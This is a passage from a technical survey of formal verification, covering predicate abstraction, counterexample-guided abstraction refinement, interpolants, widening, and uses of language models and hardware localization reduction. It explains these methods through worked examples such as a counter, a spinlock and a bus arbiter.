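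The solver must then handle all the paths inside one large formula. Cartesian abstraction is usually too coarse for such a step, because the result depends on which branch the program took, and recording every bit as "unknown" loses the connection between the bits. Beyer and colleagues therefore use exact abstraction. Applying it after every statement would take too much computation, but large-block encoding needs far fewer applications. On their benchmark C programs, this approach outperformed the traditional combination of single statements and Cartesian abstraction. *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (2022) used large-block encoding to turn programs with loops into transition systems simple enough for a method designed for circuits.

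### Pointers

A pointer is a variable that holds the memory address of another variable. In C, \*p means the value stored at the address in p. If p holds the address of x, then \*p and x are two names for the same value, and an assignment to either changes both.

Pointers complicate weakest preconditions. For example, take the assignment x := 3 and the predicate "\*p > 5". Since x doesn't appear in the predicate, substitution would leave it unchanged. But if p points to x, then \*p is 3 after the assignment and the predicate is false. The correct weakest precondition is that either p points to x and 3 > 5, or p doesn't point to x and \*p > 5. Since 3 > 5 is false, this simplifies to "p doesn't point to x, and \*p > 5".

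The assignment may or may not change each memory location that a predicate mentions, so with k locations the weakest precondition has 2^k cases. C2BP first analyzes which pointers might refer to which variables, then drops the cases that this analysis rules out.

Building the model takes much more computation when the analysis can't rule out that different pointers refer to the same element. C2BP's hardest example was a 73-line program that walks along a linked list, reversing each link, and then walks back to restore them. With seven predicates, the tools proved that the list ends up as it began. Because the analysis couldn't rule out a shared element for any pair of pointers, building the model took 747 seconds and 26,769 prover calls, almost five times as many calls as for the 6,500-line floppy driver.

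C2BP also assumes that adding a number to a pointer gives a pointer to the same object, whereas in a real C program the result may point to something else. Its models over-approximate a program only if this assumption is harmless for that program.

SLAM2 avoids the 2^k cases when it checks whether a particular error path is real. It first executes the path forwards with symbolic values and records where each pointer points before every statement. When it computes preconditions backwards along the path, it can look up the right case and ignore the others. It can't do this when it builds the Boolean program, because it has to allow for every path that leads to a statement, and the pointers may refer to different variables on each.

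## Using false alarms to find missing predicates

A person had to think of evenness to remove the counter's false alarm. But a false alarm can help find the missing predicate, because the reason the real system can't follow the run often suggests what it is. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, uses successive false alarms to improve the model until it gives a definite answer.

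### The CEGAR loop

CEGAR starts with a few predicates, such as the conditions that appear in the property, or with none at all. It then repeats five steps:

1. Build the finite model from the current predicates.
2. Search the model for a run to an error. If there is none, report that the system is safe.
3. Write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the real system can follow that run, and give it to an SMT solver.
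4. If the formula is satisfiable, report a real error, along with the values the solver found.
5. If it is unsatisfiable, the run is spurious. Find predicates that exclude it, add them, and return to step 1.

For the counter with the predicate "x = 7", the search returns the run from "not 7" to "7". The formula for this run is "x₀ = 0, and x₁ = x₀ + 2, and x₁ = 7", which is unsatisfiable. For a program, the formula contains the assignments and branch conditions along one path, so it is much smaller than a bounded model checking formula, which covers all paths up to some length.

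The loop can end with a proof or a real error. It can also produce no result, because the tool runs out of time or memory, the solver can't decide a formula, or the refinements never end. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a retrospective on Microsoft's tool, points out that stopping the loop early is no worse than getting a false alarm from any other analysis, because every model in the loop over-approximates the program. It also uses the term "progress property" for the guarantee that step 5 removes the spurious run from the model.

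### A spinlock in a Windows driver

The retrospective illustrates the loop with a spinlock, a kind of lock that protects shared data in a driver. A driver must acquire and release the lock in strict alternation. In SLAM, this rule is a small monitor program with one variable, which is either Locked or Unlocked. SLAM inserts a call to the monitor wherever the driver calls a lock function. The monitor reaches an error if the driver acquires a lock it already holds or releases one it doesn't hold, so SLAM can check the order of the calls by checking whether the error is reachable.

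The driver code in the example initializes the lock and acquires it if x > 0. It then does some work with buffers, and releases the lock if x > 0. SLAM begins with one predicate, "the lock is held", which it takes from the rule. The first model does not track x, so it can enter or skip either branch. One of the four resulting runs skips the first branch and enters the second, which releases a lock that the driver never acquired.

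The real program could follow this run only if x > 0 were false at the first test and true at the second, with nothing changing x in between. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and SLAM adds the predicate "x > 0". In the second model, both tests use the same bit, so the driver either enters both branches or skips both. Neither run breaks the rule, so SLAM has proved the code correct for every value of x without using any information about the buffers.

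### Weakest preconditions and unsatisfiable cores

The missing predicate in the spinlock example appears in the program's own text. Often it doesn't, and the tool has to derive it.

One way is to compute weakest preconditions backwards along the run. The condition at each point describes the states from which the rest of the run leads to the error. For the counter, the error is "x = 7" and the condition one step earlier is "x = 5", which the initial value 0 doesn't satisfy. Adding the predicate "x = 5" removes the one-step run. But the group of integers other than 5 and 7 still contains both 0 and 3, so the new model has a two-step run through 5 to 7. Later refinements add "x = 3", then "x = 1", then the negative odd numbers one at a time.

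On a long path, these conditions can also contain much irrelevant detail. An unsatisfiable core is a part of the formula that is contradictory by itself. It is minimal if removing any condition from it makes the rest satisfiable. In the spinlock example, a minimal core consists of the two tests of x and excludes all the work with the buffers. SLAM does something similar in its refinement step. It reduces the solver's proof that the formula is unsatisfiable to a smaller proof and uses the predicates that remain.

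A core identifies the statements that matter, but not which facts the model should track between them. For the counter, all three conditions are necessary for the contradiction, so the core is the whole formula, but none of the conditions includes evenness.

### Interpolants

An interpolant describes what the model needs to remember at one point of the run. Let A be the formula for the run up to that point, and B the formula for the rest. If A and B contradict each other, a formula I is an interpolant for them when:

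- A implies I,
- I and B contradict each other, and
- I uses only variables that occur in both A and B, plus fixed symbols such as + and ≤.

Earlier values of the program's variables occur only in A and later ones only in B, so the variables they share describe the state at the chosen point. An interpolant is therefore a statement about a single state, and the tool can use it as a predicate.

For the counter, A is "x₀ = 0 and x₁ = x₀ + 2", and B is "x₁ = 7". The interpolants include "x₁ = 2", "x₁ ≤ 2", "x₁ is even" and "x₁ ≠ 7". "x₁ ≥ 0" is not an interpolant, because 7 satisfies it. Neither is "x₁ = x₀ + 2", because x₀ doesn't occur in B. The strongest interpolant is "x₁ = 2" and the weakest is "x₁ ≠ 7".

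To remove a spurious run, the tool needs an interpolant for every state along it, and each interpolant, combined with the step that follows, must imply the next interpolant. As Rümmer explains, solvers usually compute the whole sequence at once. Every initial state satisfies the first interpolant, so every state one step later satisfies the second, and so on up to the last, which rules out the error. The refined model then has no run of that length that reaches an error, though longer or shorter runs may reach one.

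The one-step run of the counter needs a pair of interpolants, one for each state. Several pairs are possible, and they lead to very different results:

| At the start | After one step | Result of adding both as predicates |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | x = 2 | A spurious run of three steps remains. If the tool keeps choosing exact values, the loop never ends. |
| x ≠ 5 | x ≠ 7 | A spurious run of two steps remains. These are the weakest preconditions, and again the loop never ends. |
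| x ≤ 0 | x ≤ 2 | A spurious run of three steps remains. The loop can end after two more refinements. |
| x is even | x is even | The model proves that the counter is safe. |

If the solver uses upper bounds, the second refinement adds "x ≤ 4" and "x ≤ 6". The next spurious run has four steps, after which the real value is 8. No upper bound can allow 8 and exclude 7, so the solver has to use lower bounds, from "x ≥ 0" to "x ≥ 8". The model then visits 0, 2, 4 and 6, and then a group containing every integer from 8 upwards, which leads only to itself. This proves that the counter never reaches 7, without using evenness.

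All four choices remove the original false alarm by separating 0 from 5, but they divide the other integers differently. In their work on hardware, Clarke and colleagues described refinement directly as splitting a group in this way. They wanted the split that gives the smallest model, but proved that finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their tool uses a fast method that finds a good split, but not always the best one.

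### How solvers find interpolants

Solvers commonly extract interpolants from their proofs of unsatisfiability. For inequalities over the real numbers, such a proof multiplies some of the inequalities by non-negative numbers and adds them up to get something impossible. The counter's run requires these three:

- 0 ≤ −x₀ (from A)
- 0 ≤ x₀ + 2 − x₁ (from A)
- 0 ≤ x₁ − 7 (from B)

Their sum is 0 ≤ −5. The two inequalities from A add up to 0 ≤ 2 − x₁, or "x₁ ≤ 2", which is an interpolant. The variable x₀ cancels out because it occurs only in A. The total contains no variables, so B's part must cancel any variable left in A's part, which it can do only if that variable also occurs in B. This method gives the bounds "x ≤ 0" and "x ≤ 2" for the counter, but not "x is even".

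The integer formulas A, "x = 2y", and B, "x = 2z + 1", share only the variable x. Their only interpolant is that x is even, because no other statement about x follows from A and contradicts B. The logic therefore needs a way to express "2 divides x". Rümmer notes that once linear integer arithmetic includes such divisibility statements, its interpolants can always be written without "there exists" or "for all".

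Arrays are harder. Suppose A is the statement that array N equals array M with one entry changed, and B is that M and N differ at two positions. The interpolant can mention only M and N, so it can't name the changed position. It has to be something like "there exists a position such that changing that entry of M gives N", and the "there exists" can take later queries outside the logic the solver can decide.

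Interpolants from proofs tend to leave out irrelevant variables, because a proof tends to use only the facts it needs. But a path can be impossible for more than one reason. *Sliced Path Prefixes* (2015) gives a program that sets b and i to 0, increases i in a loop until it exceeds 9, and then reaches an error if b ≠ 0 and i ≠ 10. The shortest path to the error skips the loop. It is impossible because b is 0, and also because the program can't leave the loop while i is 0. The interpolant "b = 0" excludes every path to the error, while "i = 0" excludes only this one, and a tool that keeps choosing interpolants about i has to unroll the loop one turn at a time.

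### Refining only where the run failed

In the basic loop, each refinement builds a new model that tracks every predicate throughout the program, so the tool repeats work on parts it has already checked. *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002) proposed keeping one model and refining it only from the point where the spurious run fails. The BLAST tool implements this method for C programs.

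Their example is a function that must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. Its main loop acquires the lock and copies the variable `new` into `old`. It may then release the lock and add 1 to `new`. The loop repeats while `new` and `old` differ, and after it ends the function releases the lock. The code is correct because the loop can end only if `new` and `old` are equal, which means the function still holds the lock.

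BLAST first tracks only whether the function holds the lock, and finds a run that releases it inside the loop, leaves the loop and releases it again. Working backwards, it computes the following conditions for the error:

- Before the final release, the lock is free.
- Before the test that ends the loop, the lock is free and new = old.
- Before the release inside the loop, the lock is held and new + 1 = old.
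- Before the loop body copies new into old, the lock is free and new + 1 = new.

The last condition is impossible, so the run fails at the top of the loop, which Henzinger and colleagues call the pivot. BLAST takes the predicate "new = old" from the proof of this contradiction and resumes the search from the pivot. If the function releases the lock, new and old differ, so it returns to the top of the loop with the lock free. The search has already covered that situation, so it doesn't explore it again. If the function keeps the lock, new and old are equal, so the function leaves the loop and releases the lock correctly.

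The function may also start with a different loop, which uses the variable got_lock to record whether it has acquired the lock. That part needs the predicate "got_lock = 0" but not "new = old". BLAST adds the predicate there and leaves the finished part of the model unchanged, so the final proof uses different predicates in different places.

But keeping earlier work can prevent the search from finishing. Henzinger and colleagues give a small program on which the search repeats the same refinement forever if it keeps the part of the model below the pivot, but finishes if it discards that part and searches it again. BLAST therefore lets the user try different policies.

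### Removing whole families of runs

The trace abstraction method of Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski (2009) refines an over-approximation of the program's possible traces instead of its possible states. A trace is a sequence of program statements. At first the set contains every path through the program text that ends in an error, including paths that no execution could follow. Each refinement removes impossible traces, and the program is proved safe once the set is empty.

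Removing impossible traces one at a time would be impractical for a program with a loop, because each number of iterations gives a different trace. So the method builds a finite automaton, a diagram of nodes and arrows, that accepts the impossible trace and others that are impossible for the same reason.

*Multi-Threaded Software Model Checking via Parallel Trace Abstraction Refinement* (Barth and Jakobs, 2025) gives a short example. If x is positive, the program replaces it with −x. Otherwise, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from x while x is greater than −10. At the end, x = 0 is an error. One trace to the error takes the second branch and skips the loop. The interpolants are "x ≤ 0" after the branch and "x ≤ −10" after the loop test, and the second contradicts x = 0. Since each iteration of the loop preserves "x ≤ 0", the automaton can include an arrow for an iteration that starts and ends at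 the same node. It then accepts the traces for any number of iterations, so a single refinement removes them all.

The only remaining trace takes the first branch, where the change of sign leaves x negative, so x can't be 0. After removing this trace, the method reports that the program is safe. On the counter, an automaton labelled "x is even" would similarly remove the runs of every length at once.

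The automata can be removed in any order, so different processor cores can examine different traces at the same time. Barth and Jakobs added this parallel analysis to Ultimate Automizer, a tool based on trace abstraction, and tested it on 14,560 C verification tasks. They found it more effective than the sequential version and significantly faster on many of the slow tasks.

### Who invented refinement from counterexamples

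Robert Kurshan used the idea for hardware before the name CEGAR existed. The SLAM retrospective cites his 1994 book as the earliest reference its authors know. In his localization reduction, the tool starts with the few parts of the system most closely connected to the property and lets every other variable take arbitrary values. If this produces a spurious counterexample, the tool restores the actual behavior of more variables.

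Localization reduction either keeps a variable exactly or drops it. In 2000, Clarke and colleagues introduced a finer abstraction, which groups the values of related variables according to the conditions in the design. Their tool can record whether x < y, for example, without keeping the values of x and y. They also gave CEGAR its name and used it on the Fujitsu design that their other tools could not handle.

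According to its retrospective, the SLAM group independently automated the same loop for C programs at about the same time. Software posed additional problems because a program can have infinitely many states, call procedures to any depth and use several pointers to the same memory. Clarke's group shared the 2015 award of the Computer Aided Verification (CAV) conference with Kurshan, Ronald Hardin and Zvi Harel for the hardware work.

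Ken McMillan proposed using interpolants for model checking in 2003, and the following year he and three members of the BLAST group used them to find predicates.

### Current practice

Rümmer reports that newer versions of CEGAR often follow the lazy approach instead of building the full abstract system. One algorithm, Impact, keeps no list of predicates and computes new interpolants for each path it considers.

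McMillan's 2003 algorithm uses interpolants without predicate abstraction. It starts with the set of initial states and computes an interpolant that contains every state reachable in one step but no state that leads to an error within a chosen number of steps. It adds the interpolant's states to the set and repeats until the set stops growing. If the solver returns "x is even" for the counter, the next round adds nothing, so evenness is an inductive invariant. If the set grows to include a state that leads to an error, the error may not be real, so the algorithm starts again with a larger number of steps.

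Bajczi, Mondok and Molnár (2025) describe Theta, an open-source tool from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics. Its core is a CEGAR loop with interchangeable parts. The model can track predicates or the exact values of selected variables, and a refinement can use one spurious counterexample or all those found so far. For a 2025 competition, the team set Theta up to try seven methods, in an order that depended on the kind of arithmetic in the problem, and then a fallback. Three of the seven were forms of CEGAR, and the others included bounded model checking and McMillan's algorithm.

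Theta did badly in the competition, mostly because a missing setting left its first method with no time limit, so the others never ran. Two programming errors also caused some wrong answers. The team included an outdated version of Z3 among its solvers because they found that it produces much better interpolants than the newer versions.

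## When the search for predicates does not end

The progress property doesn't guarantee that the CEGAR loop ends. Each refinement removes the spurious run that caused it, but infinitely many others may remain. Each refinement also splits at least one group of states. This can go on forever in an infinite system, but the loop must end in a finite one because a group with one state can't be split further.

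### The counter never runs out of odd numbers

Refinement by weakest preconditions starts from the predicate "x = 7" and adds a predicate for one more odd number each time. After k refinements, the predicates single out the numbers 7, 5, …, 7 − 2k, and all other integers share one group. That group contains both 0, where the counter starts, and 5 − 2k, from which the counter reaches 7 in k + 1 steps. So after every refinement, the model still has a spurious run, one step longer than the one before.

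If x is a 32-bit register, the odd numbers eventually run out. Counting down from 1 wraps round to the largest odd value and continues down to 9. Once all 2^31 odd values have their own predicates, the shared group contains only even values and the proof succeeds. At one refinement a second this would take 68 years, whereas an exhaustive search of the same register takes about two seconds. With the predicate "x is even", the proof succeeds on the first search of the model, with or without wraparound.

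Interpolants can fail in the same way. They are only candidates for inductive invariants because, as Rümmer explains, an interpolant needs to fit just the steps of the run it came from, while an inductive invariant must still hold after every further step.

In practice, even the progress property can fail. *Refining Approximations in Software Predicate Abstraction* (2004) describes how this happened in SLAM, which built its models with a theorem prover that sacrificed precision for speed. Sometimes the new predicates were enough to exclude a spurious run, but the prover failed to derive the necessary implication, so the run remained in the next model and SLAM could not make further progress.

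### Completeness relative to an oracle

No procedure can find suitable predicates for every correct program, because that would decide an undecidable problem. *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking* (Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, 2002) therefore compares refinement with a stronger, imaginary method. This method starts from the error states and works backwards, adding the states one step earlier in each round. After each round, an oracle that always guesses correctly may delete conditions from the formula describing the states collected so far. For example, deleting "x ≤ n" from "x ≥ 0 and x ≤ n" leaves "x ≥ 0". Deletions enlarge the set, which can stop it growing in later rounds, but deleting too much brings in an initial state, and the proof fails.

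Their theorem is that if some sequence of deletions leads to a proof, predicate abstraction with backward refinement also finds a proof, without the oracle. The oracle can only delete conditions, so every condition in its final formula also appears among the predicates that refinement has collected after the same number of rounds. Once the predicates can express an inductive invariant that excludes the error, searching the model finds one.

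The theorem requires the tool to keep preconditions that look useless. In one of the paper's examples, the program sets x to 0 and then adds 1 in a loop for as long as x ≥ 0. It next makes two contradictory tests, y = 25 and y ≠ 25, then sets z to −1 and subtracts 1 in a second loop until z is 0. The error comes after the second loop. The tests on y are enough to prove that the error is unreachable, but refinement that works forwards from the start adds the predicates "x = 0", "x = 1", "x = 2" and so on, and never gets past the first loop.

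Backward refinement collects "z = 0", "z = 1" and "z = 2" in the last loop, but it also follows the path that skips this loop. On that path, z must be 0 right after the program sets it to −1, which gives the condition "−1 = 0". A tool that discards this impossible condition never reaches the earlier tests on y. The procedure of Ball and colleagues keeps the condition and finishes after four rounds.

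Whether the theorem covers the counter depends on how the tool writes "x = 7". If this is a single condition, the oracle can only keep it or delete it, and deleting it leaves all integers, including the initial state. Ball and colleagues point out that their methods become more powerful if the tool must write each equality as two inequalities. "x = 7" then becomes "x ≤ 7 and x ≥ 7", and the fourth refinement produces "x ≤ −1 and x ≥ −1". The oracle can delete "x ≥ −1", which leaves every integer from −1 downwards. Together with 1, 3, 5 and 7, these include every integer from which the counter could reach 7, but not 0. The theorem therefore applies, and four refinements are enough.

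The guarantee can still be useless in practice. If the error were x = 1,000,001, the same argument would need 500,001 refinements. And if the counter could add or subtract 2 at each step, it could reach every even integer, and could reach 7 from every odd one. So a proof would have to separate all the even integers from all the odd ones, which no finite set of bounds can do.

### Interpolants from a restricted language

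Jhala and McMillan (2006), in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*, proved a stronger guarantee. They call a method complete if it finds a proof whenever some finite set of predicates is enough for one, wherever those predicates come from. Adding every possible predicate one by one would also be complete, but the model can grow exponentially with the number of predicates, and Jhala and McMillan's method needs far fewer.

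The problem occurs in a short program that copies i into x and j into y, then subtracts 1 from both x and y until x is 0. If i = j, y must also be 0 at the end. Weakest preconditions give "x = 0" and "y = 0", then "x = 1" and "y = 1", and so on without end. Ordinary interpolants can produce a similar series, such as "x = i − 1" followed by "x = i − 2". The proof needs the predicate "x = y", which holds throughout the loop if i = j.

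Jhala and McMillan prevent the endless series by limiting which formulas interpolants may contain. They define a sequence of finite languages. Each language contains the one before, and every predicate appears in some language. For example, language k might allow only constants between −k and k. The tool looks for interpolants in the current language and moves to the next only if a spurious run has no interpolants in it. In this program, language 0 doesn't contain the constant 1, so the solver can't use "x = i − 1" and has to find something like "x = y".

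The proof of completeness relies on each language being finite, which means the tool can add only finitely many predicates before it either finishes or moves to the next language. If a sufficient set of predicates exists, some language m contains them all. Every spurious run then has interpolants in language m, so the tool never moves beyond it and must finish.

This would settle the two-way counter if the languages included statements such as "k divides x", because evenness would appear in language 2. But the theorem also assumes a solver that finds interpolants in the restricted language whenever they exist. Jhala and McMillan's solver handles only bounds on variables and on differences between variables, plus equalities and a limited use of arrays, so it can't express evenness. It was also complete only for rational numbers, not integers.

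To find restricted interpolants, they use a separate prover for each step of the run. The provers may pass each other only statements in the current language. If the language has no constant except 0, for example, a prover that derives "x ≤ y − 1" passes on the weaker statement "x ≤ y".

They tested the method on 13 small C programs of their own, most of which used arrays or strings. Two tools based on weakest preconditions, SatAbs and Magic, verified none of them. BLAST verified 8 with ordinary interpolants and 12 with restricted ones, each in under 30 seconds. The remaining program needed the bound 200, which didn't appear until language 200. The results show that the method can prevent divergence, but not how often divergence occurs in ordinary code, because the programs were chosen to need non-trivial loop invariants.

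Some programs have no suitable finite set of simple predicates. If one loop sets every element of an array to 0 and another checks them, the invariant has to begin "for all positions before i". Predicate abstraction can use such a predicate if it is given one, but can't build it from statements about single elements. Finding restricted interpolants also takes a lot of computation for many kinds of data. *Relaxed Stratification* proposes a looser restriction that reduces the computation and keeps the completeness guarantee.

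### Widening and the limits of a single finite abstraction

Abstract interpretation handles endless searches with widening, which deliberately jumps to a less precise description. Cousot (2024) recalls that he and Radhia Cousot tried other approaches to loops, with moderate success, before they thought of pushing unstable bounds to infinity.

For example, a loop might start i at 1 and add 1 while i ≤ 100. The analysis first finds that i lies in [1, 1], then in [1, 2]. Because the upper bound has grown, widening replaces it with infinity. The interval [1, ∞) is stable, so the analysis stops. A second phase, called narrowing, then uses the loop condition to reduce the interval to [1, 100].

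Some researchers argued that this was unnecessary because a finite set of descriptions could always give the same result. In *Comparing the Galois Connection and Widening/Narrowing Approaches to Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot (1992) agreed that a finite set is enough for any one program, but showed that no finite set is enough for all programs. If the loop runs from n₁ to n₂ instead, the answer is the interval [n₁, n₂]. There are infinitely many such intervals, so no finite set contains them all.

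For this loop, a tool could take the two numbers from the program's text. To show that this isn't possible in general, Cousot and Cousot give a recursive function that returns X − 10 if X is above 100, and otherwise applies itself four times, starting from X + 33. Interval analysis finds that the result in the second case lies between 91 and 93, although neither number appears in the program.

They also describe an analysis that uses remainders. The counter's first two values are 0 and 2, and the most precise description that covers both is "a multiple of 2". Adding 2 to a multiple of 2 gives another multiple of 2, so the analysis stops. It has shown that the counter is always even without using a counterexample. It also works if the counter can subtract 2. For a counter that starts at 3 and adds 6, it finds that every value is 3 more than a multiple of 6.

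But an analysis with infinitely many possible descriptions and a crude widening can do worse than a finite one. Suppose X starts at 1 and each pass through a loop either adds 1 or resets it to 0. The interval grows from [1, 1] to [0, 2]. Because both bounds moved, widening replaces them with minus infinity and infinity, which leaves no information about X. A finite analysis that tracks only signs finds that X is never negative. Cousot and Cousot fix this by making a falling lower bound stop at 0 before going to minus infinity.

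### How far refinement answers the argument

CEGAR builds a different finite abstraction for each program rather than using one for all, and Cousot and Cousot themselves showed that each program has one that works. Ball and colleagues go further and say that refinement can be understood as widening with "'optimal' guidance".

This reply is weaker than it may seem. Cousot and Cousot show that a suitable finite abstraction exists by building one from the result of the widening analysis, which a refinement tool doesn't have in advance. The result of Ball and colleagues covers only widenings that delete conditions, but the remainder analysis creates a new condition by computing a greatest common divisor. On the two-way counter, the remainder analysis finishes almost immediately, while refinement by weakest preconditions never finishes, even though the two-state parity model would be enough.

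Refinement also succeeds on some programs where the oracle's deletions fail. Ball and colleagues describe one with two independent branches. The proof for one branch needs the predicate "x = y", but working backwards through that branch never produces it. Working backwards through the other branch does, and refinement can then use the predicate in both branches, whereas the oracle can only delete conditions from the formula it already has.

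Refinement also has a systematic way to continue after a failure, since a spurious counterexample at least identifies a run that the next model must exclude. When a widening analysis is too imprecise, its result is inconclusive, and somebody has to design a better widening or a better set of descriptions. Ball and colleagues consider a general comparison of the two approaches futile because widening has no refinement loop.

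### Language models as a source of invariants

A person quickly sees that the counter stays even, and a solver can check this in one query. Researchers have therefore begun to use large language models to propose invariants and predicates.

*Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) combines language models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the SMT solver Z3. The model proposes an invariant, and Z3 checks each condition that an inductive invariant must meet. If a check fails, the model tries again. This method solved all 133 problems in the Code2Inv benchmark, while the original Code2Inv system, which used reinforcement learning, solved 92.

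Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, ran a larger test on 866 C programs with loops from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The programs averaged 52 lines, and many had several loops, functions, arrays or pointers. In Quokka, a language model reads the program and proposes one statement at the start of a loop. Ultimate Automizer, the tool based on trace abstraction, then runs two checks in parallel:

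- whether the statement is an invariant
- whether the program is safe if we assume the statement

In the paper's example, the program must never reach x = 700, and the model generates the candidate invariant that x always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. Proving this is enough, because 700 leaves remainder 0.

Wei and colleagues tested nine models. Automizer verified the fewest proposals from Llama-3.1-8B (342) and the most from GPT-5.2 (710). Larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones may well exceed these figures. Further training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on invariants that Automizer had found raised its total only from 419 to 431.

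They also compared Quokka with two earlier systems, upgraded to use GPT-5.2. Clause2Inv builds invariants from pieces of the model's proposals, and LEMUR can prompt the model for further invariants to help prove the first. The table shows how many programs each system solved that Automizer alone did not solve in the same time.

| System | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 500 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka, best of 8 proposals | 41 | 25 | 3 |
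| Clause2Inv | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| LEMUR | 15 | 13 | 2 |

The gains almost disappear at 500 seconds, so on these programs the models mostly saved time. Quokka also ran 16 checks at once to test its eight proposals, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computing power. The results were better on a separate set of hard programs that Automizer alone could not solve in ten minutes. Quokka solved 24 of them and LEMUR 20.

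Language models can also propose predicates for hardware. *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026) uses such predicates in an algorithm that builds an inductive invariant by excluding unwanted states. In its example, y = x + 2 in every reachable state, but the algorithm describes states one bit at a time. In one state it has to exclude, all six bits of y and the second-lowest bit of x are 1. Here y is 63, so x would have to be 61, whose second-lowest bit is 0. The predicate "y = x + 2" excludes this state and many others at once.

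### What a wrong proposal costs

A useless predicate may double the number of abstract states and add many solver queries, but it can't hide an error, because the model over-approximates the system for any choice of predicates.

A proposed invariant needs more care, because assuming a false one can remove real runs from the analysis. If a language model proposed "x is always below 5" for the counter and the tool accepted it, the tool could "prove" that the counter never reaches 8. Quokka therefore reports that a program is safe only if Automizer has verified the proposal and proved the program safe under it. If Automizer finds an error while assuming the proposal, the error is real even if the proposal is false, because an assumption can only remove runs. In all other cases, Quokka returns "unknown". A false proposal can therefore waste time, but it can't lead to a wrong verdict as long as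 Automizer is correct.

Wei and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen checks that had timed out and found a false invariant in only 7. The most common problem, in 23 cases, was that the model had repeated the property to be proved, exactly or almost exactly, which gave Automizer no help. Another 9 proposals were true but trivial, such as simple bounds, and 5 were strong invariants that Automizer still couldn't check in time. In the other 6 cases, the model's invariant was correct but the property was false.

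## Results in hardware verification

Circuits suit these methods better than most programs do. A circuit has a fixed number of registers, so it has finitely many states and the refinement loop must end, given enough time and memory. The design also stops changing when the manufacturer sends it to the factory, so a proof about the final version applies to every chip made from it. Errors found after that point are expensive. When users learned in 1994 that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, Intel set aside $475 million, mostly to replace the chips.

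Testing before manufacture is also very slow. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that a simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at 2 or 3 clock cycles per second, whereas the chip itself ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation on a large server farm before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

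### Turning registers into free inputs

On each clock tick, a circuit computes the next value of every register from the current values and the inputs. Kurshan's localization reduction replaces registers that seem irrelevant to the property with free inputs, which can take any value on any tick. The real values are among those allowed, so the smaller circuit over-approximates the original.

Suppose a circuit shares a bus between devices A and B. A 64-bit timer adds 1 on every tick. On the next tick, the circuit grants the bus to A if the timer's top bit is 0 and to B if it is 1. Two one-bit registers record the grants, and the circuit must never grant the bus to both devices. A simpler technique, cone of influence reduction, deletes only registers that can't affect the property, so it has to keep the timer. Localization reduction can remove the timer and replace its top bit with a free input,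 which can be 0 or 1 on any tick. This leaves two registers and at most four states. Whatever value the free input takes, the circuit grants the bus to only one device, which proves the property.

Another property, that the bus never changes hands on two ticks in a row, depends on part of the timer. It holds in the real circuit because the top bit flips only once every 2^63 ticks. The reduced circuit gives a false alarm because it replaces that bit with a free input, which can flip on every tick. The proof succeeds if we restore the top two bits and leave the other 62 free. The top bit can then flip only when the second-highest bit goes from 1 to 0, so it can't flip again on the next tick. Restoring the top bit alone isn't enough, because it flips whenever the lower bits carry into it, and those would still be free.

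A tool has to find those two bits automatically. According to Clarke and colleagues, Kurshan's method uses a graph of the dependencies between variables to help choose what to restore.

### What refinement achieved on real designs

The CEGAR tool that Clarke and colleagues built for hardware also turns distant variables into free inputs, but it can keep partial information about other variables by grouping their values. They compared it with the same model checker using only cone of influence reduction, on four public designs and three industrial ones from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software.

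| Design | Variables | Removed by cone of influence | Abstracted at the start | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys 3 | 190 | 0 | 173 | 41 times |
| Synopsys 2 | 101 | 0 | 84 | 15 times |
| Synopsys 1 | 72 | 0 | 50 | 11 times |
| PCI bus | 50 | 4 | 12–13 | 4.3 times |
| Waterpress | 6 | 0–1 | 4 | 1.6 times |
| Gigamax | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1.5 times |
| Guidance | 40 | 30 | 34–39 | 1.2 times |

The gains were largest on the industrial designs, where cone of influence reduction removed nothing. Clarke and colleagues also claim that the search used an order of magnitude less memory. Their average figures support this only for Waterpress, where memory use fell by a factor of 39. On the other six designs, it fell by a factor of between about 2 and 7.

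The Fujitsu experiment was a harder test, on a multimedia processor with a co-processor, a graphics controller and five bridges connecting buses that ran at different speeds or used different protocols. Clarke and colleagues wanted to check that data transfers over these buses worked correctly. A transfer has four phases. In the first, several components may request the bus, but only the one with the highest priority may continue.

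The original design had about 61,500 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Leaving out three processing and input/output units reduced it to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu's engineers then removed the data path, the part that carries the data, which left about 500 latches. Clarke and colleagues translated the result into 9,500 lines of the model checker's language.

Two other model checkers failed on this version of the design, although one of them used cone of influence reduction. The CEGAR tool abstracted 144 of about 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a bug that nobody had noticed, even though engineers had already checked the design with another method, in which a user supplies conditions to restrict the search. Clarke and colleagues don't describe the bug or give the running time, so the experiment shows that abstraction made the check possible but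 not how much work it took. People also did much of the abstraction themselves, by removing seven-eighths of the 4,000 registers before the tool started.

### Simulating with unknown values

A circuit simulator can abstract a signal by giving it the value X, meaning that it could be 0 or 1. An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, because the unknown input doesn't matter. With inputs 1 and X, it outputs X. If a simulation starts with every register at X and still produces a definite output, the circuit produces that output from every starting state.

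Symbolic trajectory evaluation combines the unknown value X with symbolic simulation, in which a signal can also be a formula such as "a and not b". One simulation then covers every value of a and b. Besides 0, 1 and X, Intel's version has a fourth value for contradictory information. Kaivola and colleagues explain that each simulation over-approximates all the real runs that match its inputs, so any property it establishes holds for the circuit.

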